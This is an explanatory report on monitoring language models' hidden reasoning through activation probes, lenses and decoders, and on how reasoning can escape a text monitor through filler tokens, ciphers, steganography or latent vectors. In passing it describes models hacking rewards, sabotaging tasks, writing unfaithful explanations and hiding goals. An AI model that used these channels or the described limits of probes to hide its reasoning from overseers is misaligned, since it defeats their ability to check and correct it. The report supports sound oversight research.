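# Activation probes as oversight for latent and steganographic reasoning

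## How reasoning can escape a reader of the text

Activation probing means examining a language model through the numbers it computes internally, alongside or instead of the text it produces. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers to predict a property, such as whether the model is working on a calculation that its text does not show. The more common method of oversight is to read the working that a model writes out before it answers. Probing is of interest because a model can sometimes reason without writing its working down, or can write it in a form that no reader understands.

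### Tokens, layers and the chain of thought

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position, it starts with a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Part of this computation, the attention step, also brings in information from earlier positions. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and any vector the model computes at one layer and one position an activation. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. Each run is called a forward pass. Nearly all leading systems use this design, which is called the transformer.

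Models do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought. Developers of reasoning models train for this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer and mostly doesn't reward or penalise the steps themselves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the chain of thought as unusually informative for this reason, since it can contain things that training penalises in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave. When models have exploited a flaw in their training or sabotaged a task, their chain of thought has often included explicit statements of intent such as "Let's hack". A text monitor, meaning a person or a second model that judges behaviour from the chain of thought and the final output, can catch such cases before the action takes effect.

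Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why reading a model's written reasoning might work as oversight. The first is that a model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. That helps in practice, but a change in training could remove the tendency. The stronger reason is that a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and each layer passes its output to the next, but nothing within the network carries information from a late layer back to an early one. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer, as input for the next step. Because models learn what tokens mean by predicting human writing, people can by default understand this text.

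*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes a safety argument in two parts. The developer first shows that the model cannot carry out a dangerous task without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would detect the reasoning if the model wrote it down. Without the first part, a clean transcript proves little, because the model might have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

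The argument depends on the text being understandable (legibility) and containing the reasoning that matters (coverage), two properties that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes to measure. Korbak and colleagues expect neither to last automatically. More reinforcement learning could make the text less like ordinary English, direct training on the chain of thought could make it a worse record of how the model decides, and new architectures could remove the need to write reasoning out. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. For harms that do not, a benign-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety.

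### How many steps fit in one pass

The necessity argument requires a measure of how much a model can compute between one readable token and the next. The number of layers is only a rough measure, because engineers disagree on what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrow a measure from complexity theory. They break the network's computation into elementary operations that take at most two inputs each, and find the longest chain in which each operation has to wait for the one before. Operations that can run in parallel don't lengthen the chain. For example, adding eight numbers takes three rounds rather than seven, because four pairs can be summed at once, then two, then one. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain that doesn't pass through a point a person can interpret,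 such as a written token.

For Google's Gemma 3 models they calculate upper bounds between 4,490 operations, for the version with one billion parameters, and 11,662, for the one with 27 billion. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a somewhat different set of elementary operations, so their counts are not directly comparable, but they give a convenient approximation for a standard transformer:

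depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of the residual stream vector and S the number of tokens in the context. For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the context with meaningless dots raises the logarithm by one and the depth by 60, a little over one per cent. If the model instead feeds an internal vector back to its first layer and runs again, the depth rises by another 4,920 each time, reaching 496,920 after a hundred such steps. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

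Feeding a written token back also gives the model another pass of computation, but the chain then runs through text a person can read, so the count of opaque steps resets to zero.

The dots can still help, because each one gives the model another column of activations, and the columns can work in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) illustrates this with the task of finding three items in a list that sum to zero. One dot can hold the sum of the first and second items, another the sum of the first and third, and so on through all the pairs; a later layer then checks whether any remaining item completes a triple. As long as the number of dots grows polynomially with the input, a transformer with filler tokens stays within the complexity class TC⁰, roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. A sufficiently long written chain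 of thought lets the transformer solve problems outside that class.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) uses a shell game in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. Under a standard conjecture, a transformer of fixed size can track the ball internally for only a limited number of moves before it has to write down where the ball is. By contrast, the model can compute a running total modulo 3 in parallel, without writing down intermediate totals, so a correct total does not prove that the model used its written notes.

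The bounds describe what an architecture permits, and an actual model may use far less. The finding that extra tokens barely matter also holds only for layers that combine positions through attention. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that with recurrent layers, which pass a state from each token to the next, the bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so filler could add depth there as well. The open-weight model Kimi K3 already uses related layers, and Sheffield and colleagues find that its depth per layer is markedly higher than that of standard transformers. They also discuss OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of its predecessors, for unclear reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist has put the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which Sheffield and colleagues estimate still leaves room for a two- or threefold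 increase over the models that came just before it.

### The same sum in five channels

A model asked to add 17 and 26, double the result, and subtract 9 needs two intermediate values, 43 and 86, to reach the answer, 77. A large model could do this in a single pass, so the example is only meant to show what a reader would see in each case.

| Channel | What stands between question and answer | Where the 43 is |
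|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | "17 + 26 = 43. Twice 43 is 86. 86 − 9 = 77." | In the text, for anyone to read |
| Filler tokens | A row of dots, or counting from one to twenty | In the activations only |
| Encoded reasoning | Lines of visible gibberish, in which one string stands for 43 and another for 86 | In the text, under a code |
| Steganographic reasoning | A sensible paragraph about planting a garden, some feature of which stands for 43 and later for 86 | In the text, under a cover |
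| Continuous latent thought | No words; the model passes a few vectors back to itself | In those vectors, if it is anywhere |

Filler tokens differ from tokens in the two coded channels because the model uses only the extra computation they allow, so replacing the dots with letters of the alphabet would make little difference. In a cipher, the particular symbols matter, and changing the one that stands for 43 makes the rest of the calculation go wrong. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) call tokens of this second kind load-bearing in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*.

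Steganographic reasoning also requires the tokens to carry the calculation, but the calculation is hidden in text about something else. According to the abstract of *NEST* (ICML 2026), this is difficult because the model has to compute the next intermediate result and fit it into coherent prose that answers an unrelated question, all within one forward pass. It then has to recover that result from its own prose to continue. Steganographic messaging is easier because someone gives the model the secret, such as the number 43, and the model only has to conceal it. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

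In continuous latent thought, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input, without choosing a token between steps. Experimental systems such as Coconut work this way. Of the five channels, this channel is the only one that allows great depth without any text.

Formal measures of depth do not always distinguish these channels by how much a reader can see. Sheffield and colleagues count written tokens as readable whenever the model originally learned them from human material, even if later training has garbled them, so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins. A model reasoning in cipher would therefore have the same low depth as one reasoning in plain English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice of interpretable points to judgement, so their measure of depth would jump as soon as the text stopped being understandable.

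### Unfaithful and internalised reasoning

An unfaithful chain of thought is a different failure. Suppose the model finds 77 in a hint hidden in the prompt, then writes out the sum as if it had done the arithmetic. The text is legible but misreports where the answer came from, whereas the garden paragraph gives no account of the sum at all. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes earlier experiments of this type, in which researchers planted a bias in a set of example questions and models followed it while writing plausible explanations that didn't mention it. A chain of thought can be unfaithful without any hidden multi-step reasoning behind it.

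Reasoning can also become internalised. Developers can train a model to do in one pass what it used to write in several steps, so that it answers 77 at once and the reader again doesn't see the 43. But the model gains no depth, as Sheffield and colleagues point out. It fits more of the work into its existing layers, and the number of layers still limits how much it can do in one pass.

### Two words with several meanings

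Researchers do not agree on what to call reasoning that escapes a reader. Schulz's 2025 roadmap uses "encoded reasoning" for any chain of thought that a model uses to think in ways a monitor cannot observe, and divides it into three forms. In linguistic drift, the model develops a private dialect; evaluators had already found OpenAI's o3 using words in odd, non-standard ways. A reader can tell that they are missing something, and would understand it if the model explained it as clearly as possible. In steganography, the model hides its reasoning in normal-looking text, so the reader notices nothing. In alien reasoning, the model uses familiar words for concepts that no human has. The reader notices that they do not understand, as a layperson would with a proof in abstract mathematics, but no explanation would help. The forms can overlap, since a model could hide alien concepts in normal-looking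 text.

*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* (Arike, Subramani and Biswas, 2025) likewise places steganography under encoded reasoning. Skaf and colleagues use "steganographic" more broadly than either, for any reasoning that the model relies on and a given monitor fails to detect. Their monitor simply searched for forbidden words, so a model that swapped those words for other letters met the definition, even though a human reader would have seen at once that the text was odd.

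From here on, this report uses the narrower definitions that Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel gave in 2026. Encoded reasoning is step-by-step reasoning in a visibly illegible form, with no attempt to disguise it. Steganographic reasoning uses innocent-looking text as working memory for a different computation. Steganographic messaging uses such text to hide information the model already has, without computing in the text. By these definitions, the experiments by Skaf and colleagues concern encoded reasoning.

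### What remains in the activations

In every row of the table, the model computes with activations. If it prints 77 after a row of dots, its layers produced that number, and an overseer with access to the model's internals can look there for the computation. Brauer and colleagues point out that even when a filler token means nothing to a reader, the residual stream at that token can hold a lot of usable information. Methods such as probes and the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's own output layer, are attempts to extract this information.

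Information can be present in a model's activations without anyone being able to read it. Schulz observes that choosing a token reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to a single vocabulary entry, and that this compression is much of what makes text easy to monitor. The vector itself holds many overlapping features, which researchers can so far separate only in part. Even fully decoding the vector would have limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that a snapshot of a computation's state at a single point may reveal little about the procedure. For example, an overseer who finds 43 in an activation does not yet know that the model got it by adding 17 and 26, or that it will go on to double it.

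There is also reason to expect the channels to differ. An ordinary pretrained model processes filler tokens with the same layers it uses to predict human text, and Brauer and colleagues found that its computation there resembled a normal single pass spread across the tokens. In continuous latent thought systems like Coconut, by contrast, training directly adjusts the vectors to be useful to the next pass. Sheffield and colleagues warn that this kind of optimisation can change a representation in ways that match no human concept. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that the logit lens might turn such vectors back into words, but assumed in their calculations that it could not.

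## How activations are read

A readout turns activations into evidence that a person can use. Readouts differ mainly in how much the overseer must know beforehand. An overseer who suspects that a model is adding 17 and 26 can check the activations for 43, but one who doesn't know what the model is working on needs a method that proposes candidates.

| Readout | What the overseer supplies | What comes out |
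|---|---|---|
| Linear or attention probe | Activations labelled with the property of interest | A probability or an estimated number |
| Concept vector | The name of a concept | A similarity score at each token |
| Logit lens | Nothing beyond the model itself | A ranked list of tokens |
| Jacobian lens | A sample of ordinary text | A ranked list of tokens |
| Decoder that answers in words | Usually a second trained model, sometimes a question | A phrase or a few sentences |

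### Linear probes and attention probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number x to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a three-number activation might be h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.6. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, adding b gives a score of 0.5, and the sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62. If the property is "the model is doing arithmetic", the probe's estimated probability is about 62 per cent. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

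To obtain w and b, a researcher collects activations with known labels, such as 1 where the model was doing arithmetic and 0 where it wasn't, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. Without the sigmoid, the same weighted sum can estimate a quantity, such as the intermediate value itself. Researchers often train a separate probe at each layer, because a value may appear only partway through the network. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run. Most of the effort goes into getting labels, which is hard when nobody can read the reasoning.

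A basic probe covers one token position, and an overseer often doesn't know which position matters. One solution is to average the activations first, as Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, did across a run of filler tokens. Averaging dilutes a signal that sits in one place. If one position out of a hundred would score 5 and the others 0, the average is 0.05. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each position t:

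aₜ = softmaxₜ(q · hₜ)

p = sigmoid(Σₜ aₜ (w · hₜ) + b)

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and q is a second learned vector that determines which positions get the most weight. If the trained q puts 0.9 of the weight on the informative position, the score in the example rises from 0.05 to 4.5. Adding q roughly doubles the number of parameters, which increases the risk that the probe fits accidental features of a small training set.

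### Concept vectors

A concept vector replaces the labelled examples with a name. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, gave a model a short text containing an empty reasoning section followed by a name, such as "Sally Ride", and recorded the activation at the last token. They then subtracted the model's activations for random, unrelated words:

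v = h(concept) − average h(unrelated words)

The subtraction takes out much of what any word would produce in that position. To search a reasoning trace for Sally Ride, they compared v with the activation at each token by cosine similarity:

cos(v, h) = (v · h) / (|v| |h|)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For v = (1, 0, 1) and the same h as before, it is 2.5 / (1.41 × 2.29), or about 0.77. A cosine similarity means little by itself, so Fang and Marks, who were searching text written in a cipher, compared the similarities they measured with those for random concepts.

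The method finds only concepts that the overseer thought to look for. It also relies on the model representing Sally Ride in much the same way when her name appears in the input as when she comes up in an intermediate step of solving a problem.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs neither labels nor a list of suspects, only the model's own output layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

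W is the model's output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, and norm is the rescaling the model always applies before its output layer. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with rows (1, 0, 0) for "43", (0, 1, 1) for "garden" and (0, 0, 1) for "the". If we skip the rescaling, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) gives scores of 2, −0.5 and 0.5, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.77, 0.06 and 0.17. The lens ranks "43" first, even if the model goes on to print a dot.

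Because layers only add to the residual stream, a late activation is already partly in the format that the output layer decodes. Earlier layers can use a different format, so the logit lens often gives nonsense there.

The lens is also limited to tokens in the model's vocabulary. A concept that takes several tokens to write appears as a fragment at best, and a concept with no name may slightly raise the scores of many tokens without bringing any of them to the top. The lens may also miss information that the model represents but is never about to output, such as the part of speech of the current word.

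Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* that a nonsensical reading can be misleading. They gave short arithmetic problems to Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same four blocks of layers in a loop. After the fourth block, the top tokens under the logit lens included "unity", "friendships" and "impulse". When they passed the same activation through the model's two closing blocks before the output layer, the top tokens were all digits. After the first block, the results were reversed, with the logit lens giving digits and the longer route giving words like "answer" and "clarification". An overseer using only one of the two lenses would have wrongly concluded that half of these activations held no numbers.

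### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that corrects for the change of format between layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case it records how much each number in the final activation would change if one nudged each number in an earlier activation. The researchers at Anthropic calculate this table at many positions in many texts and take the average:

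J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), for all t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Each layer has its own matrix J. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The average includes later positions t′, so the lens can show words that the model might say later. It is also taken over many texts, because the derivative on a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with its particular use in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand passages of 128 tokens, though ten passages were enough to beat older lenses.

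One of those, the tuned lens, also learns a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on problems with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of that step. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, attributes this to regression, which fits the matrix to everything that correlates with an activation, including results the model computes only in later layers. A derivative captures only the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger that later computation.

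Some experiments with this lens involve reasoning that the text doesn't show. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens went from "arithmetic" in the earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones, before the last layers switched to the next piece of the sentence. The copied words had nothing to do with the calculation, so they served much as filler tokens do. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps. At the final token, the top token was first 21, then 42 some layers later, and the answer, 49, only near the end of the network.

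The reviewer replicated the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. However, the reviewer expects the lens to miss some important content and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

The lens also misses concepts that have a token. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how long the line is, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked for the length of a line in the same passage, the model answered correctly, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. They suggest that the model can do well-practised tasks without using the part of its activations that the lens picks up, and that a harmful habit could become automatic in the same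 way. They therefore don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring.

Other researchers have since applied the lens to reasoning in ordinary text, where the overseer can also read the chain of thought. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compares the lens's readings with what a model wrote while playing a repeated game, starting 605 tokens before the model first used the word "exploit". *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses the lens to look for unfaithful reasoning.

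### Decoders that answer in words

A list of tokens such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other, so several methods produce phrases or sentences instead. The simplest, known as patchscopes, inserts an activation into a new prompt and has the same model describe it.

An activation oracle is a language model trained further to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) give it a prompt containing a layer number, placeholder tokens and a question in plain English, and insert activations from the model under study at the placeholders. The oracle does not see the text the activations came from. During training, it answers yes-or-no questions about that text, predicts the words before or after the activations, and answers questions about system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model.

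Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in English without being given a question about it. One model, the verbaliser, writes the description, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions could therefore become a private code that only the reconstructor can use. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), developers guard against this by first training both models on Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

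Most tests of these decoders look for hidden facts or goals. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to name each writer's native language, wording the question 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the essay. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies an oracle to models that deny having a hidden goal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) comes closer to testing reasoning, with a task in which the oracle predicts what answer a model would give if interrupted partway through its chain of thought. Gurnee and colleagues also tried their own related decoder on the silent sum about the crooked painting, but they reported only that one example and no success rate. These tests don't show how well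 such decoders would follow a long hidden calculation.

The fluency of the answers makes them harder to check. A decoder might roughly reconstruct the original text from an activation and then answer from that text, a problem known as text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three models with different secrets processed the same text, and the verbaliser gave three different answers, which it could not have got from the text.

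Even a description that draws on the activation can be a poor account of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment by Chalnev in which the decoder's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from a thousand candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Training for reconstruction rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, which may not be what an overseer wants to know. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also finds that further training can make an oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

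### Detection and content recovery

An overseer may want to detect whether a model is doing arithmetic behind a row of dots, or to learn the result, such as 43. The usual score for detection is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three passages with hidden arithmetic, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three without. The passage with arithmetic scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

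The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise at a particular threshold. A probe can also get a high AUROC without detecting hidden arithmetic. If all the passages with hidden arithmetic were longer than the others, for example, a probe could reach an AUROC of 1 by measuring length.

To measure content recovery, Gurnee and colleagues use pass@k, the share of known intermediate values that appear among the top k tokens at any layer. Checking every layer gives the right value many chances to appear in the lens's output, so it helps to know how often wrong values also appear. When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the top tokens included "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty", so the right answer is easier to pick out for someone who already knows it.

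### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can produce a value that the model never computed. Suppose one entry in an early layer's activation is 17 and another is 26, and the model hasn't yet added them. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on each returns 43. It will also be right about sums that it never saw in training, so accuracy on new examples doesn't expose the problem. More powerful probes make the problem worse, since a small neural network can carry out multiplications and comparisons that a weighted sum cannot.

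Control tasks measure how much of the result comes from the probe itself. In the classic version, researchers give each input an arbitrary label, fixed in advance, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, any success must come from memorisation, and the gap between the real task and the control is more informative than the raw accuracy. Arithmetic needs a different control, such as training the probe to find a value the task doesn't require, like 17 − 26, or training it on the activations that enter the first layer, before any computation has taken place. If the probe finds 43 just as easily in those activations, finding it in layer 30 is not evidence that the model computed it.

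A model may compute a value without using it to produce its answer. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge this about their own filler-token probes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats readings from the Jacobian lens as descriptions, not as evidence of causal use. A concept may also appear in a reading simply because the prompt contained it. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy a sentence, a concept appeared in the lens almost as often when the prompt merely mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to think about it.

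To find out whether a model uses a value, researchers have to change it. The standard method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model adds 17 + 26 in one run and 17 + 30 in a second, then doubles each sum and subtracts 9, giving 77 and 85. A researcher replaces the activation that seems to hold 43 in the first run with the one that seems to hold 47 in the second. If the model uses that value, the first run should now output 85. A change to some other number would show only that the patch had disturbed something.

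Copying a whole activation copies everything in it, possibly including the final answer. Gurnee and colleagues instead swap two concepts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. After they swapped "spider" for "ant" in its activations, it answered 6. Over 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check that the "spider" vector didn't already contain the answer, they also swapped the answers directly. The spider swap took effect earlier in the network than the answer swap, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

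They also show that most of what a probe responds to can have little direct influence on the model's answer. For 90 two-step questions, they built a probe for the unspoken intermediate concept and split its direction into two parts. The part that the Jacobian lens could express, typically 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, was enough to change the answer in 61 per cent of cases. The remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they kept the first part fixed.

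Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on the task. When a model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Researchers then replaced the "Spanish" representation with the one for "French". The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Causal tests can also mislead. Pushing an activation hard enough in some direction may change the answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. Removing a value may have no effect because another part of the network holds a copy. The result can also depend on what replaces the original value. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) tested a chess model that reasons in continuous vectors. Replacing the vectors with random noise of the same size made no measurable difference to its play, but setting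 them to exactly zero made its play collapse. The zeroing test alone might have suggested that the model depended on the vectors' content.

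## What models compute over filler tokens

An overseer has reason to probe activations at filler tokens only if models do useful computation there. Researchers can test this without reading activations, by comparing a model's accuracy when it answers immediately with its accuracy when a run of dots or numbers separates the question from the answer.

### Early models and small trained ones

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with strings of periods on eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from school science to algebra word problems. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on some. This was a weak test because seven of the tasks had little to gain from extra computation of any kind. Written reasoning itself added more than five percentage points only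 on the algebra problems, where it raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent.

Pfau and colleagues instead chose a problem that suits parallel work, searching a list for three items that sum to zero, and trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters to solve it. With twelve items per list, the model scored 100 per cent with dots. Without them it scored 66 per cent, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. To check that the model was doing relevant computation over the dots, the researchers froze it and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer of them. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98 per cent when the layer had access to 60 per cent of them. On a version easy enough to solve without filler, the layer needed only 2 per cent of the dots to score 100 per cent, which suggests that it was not solving the problem itself.

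The model learned to use the dots when half of its training examples wrote out every pairwise sum in a fixed order, a procedure in which no step depends on another. When every example had dots in place of written steps, it did no better than a model without dots. Training on examples in which each step depended on an earlier result gave no benefit in eight of nine runs, and in the ninth the model hardly used the dots. Reasoning in human writing mostly has dependent steps like these, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although the architecture allowed it.

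### Recent models gain without special training

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Filler tokens raised its accuracy from 45 to 51 per cent (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷), although Greenblatt had not trained the model to use them.

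Repeating the problem several times helped too. Repeats are not pure filler because their content is relevant, so they may work for a different reason. A model processes the start of a problem before it has seen the question at the end, but when it processes a second copy, the whole question is already in context. Pfau and colleagues had built a small task with this structure, in which a scrambled list was followed by the rule for unscrambling it. A model they trained with the list repeated after the rule got 93.6 per cent right, against 78.7 per cent without the repeat. A text monitor can see no more of the model's working in a repeated question than in a row of dots.

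Greenblatt then tested questions that chain facts together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to find Tesla's age at death, 86, before it can find the element, radon. Earlier evidence on such two-hop questions was mixed. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts so that the models could not have memorised the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

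In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models on questions that used only facts they already know, chosen so that guessing the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. When Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning, it got 96.8 per cent of the questions right. Models did much worse without written reasoning, but filler that counted from 1 to 300 raised their scores. Gemini 3 Pro went from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 went from 17 to 31 per cent on two-hop questions, but only from 5 to 7 per cent on three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

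The Gemini 3 Pro results are somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt tried to work around this by writing the start of its reply and marking any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He puts the probability that unreported reasoning substantially inflated the scores at a bit less than 10 per cent.

Filler helps with steps that have to happen in order, even though it adds almost no serial depth. Perhaps two or three hops already fit within the layers, but the model often recalls a fact too late to use it, and the extra positions give it more chances. Another of Greenblatt's tests is consistent with this explanation. He put tables of the necessary facts in the prompt, so that Opus 4.5 only had to look them up, and repeated the problem and the tables. The model then answered all the three-hop questions and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop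 ones. Models also did better at adding up several unrelated facts, which they can recall in parallel, than at chaining the same number of facts, though the difference was smaller than he had expected.

### Which models gain, and from which tokens

Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on four-digit multiplication, arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a snippet of code. They report improvements of up to 13 percentage points. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the models on two of the tasks, with counting from 1 to 100 as the filler. Each prompt included ten solved examples.

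| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
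| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain far more, 30 points on arithmetic, but this number is unreliable because the model wrote out actual reasoning in about 90 per cent of its replies when asked to count before answering. The researchers discarded those replies, and the remaining problems may have been easier than average. Results from Opus 4.5 suggest how large this effect could be. It scored 67.4 per cent on the replies left after such filtering, but 57 per cent when the researchers wrote the filler and "Answer:" into its reply themselves, which left it no room to reason in words. Outsiders cannot begin a reply this way for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5.

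Filler can change how a model responds as well as how much it computes, so the type of filler can matter. Opus 4.5 gained accuracy from almost all of the 17 types and lost accuracy with none. With Qwen3-235B, the effect depended on the prompt as well as the tokens. Digits of pi lowered its multiplication score when the prompt had no solved examples and raised it when there were ten. Lists of animal names cut the multiplication score of a related model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 90.6 per cent to almost zero, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length.

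Filler placed before the question serves as a control, because the model cannot use those tokens to work on a question it has not yet read. For Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question added 8.9 points on multiplication, compared with 1.6 points when the repetitions came before it.

In a stricter control on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier, including the question. On multiplication without solved examples, accuracy was 57.3 per cent without filler, 60.9 per cent with ordinary filler and 60.7 per cent with the blocked filler. The blocked tokens couldn't have held any work on the question for a probe to find. The gain may have come from extra tokens shifting positions and redistributing attention. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that hidden reasoning took place at the filler positions.

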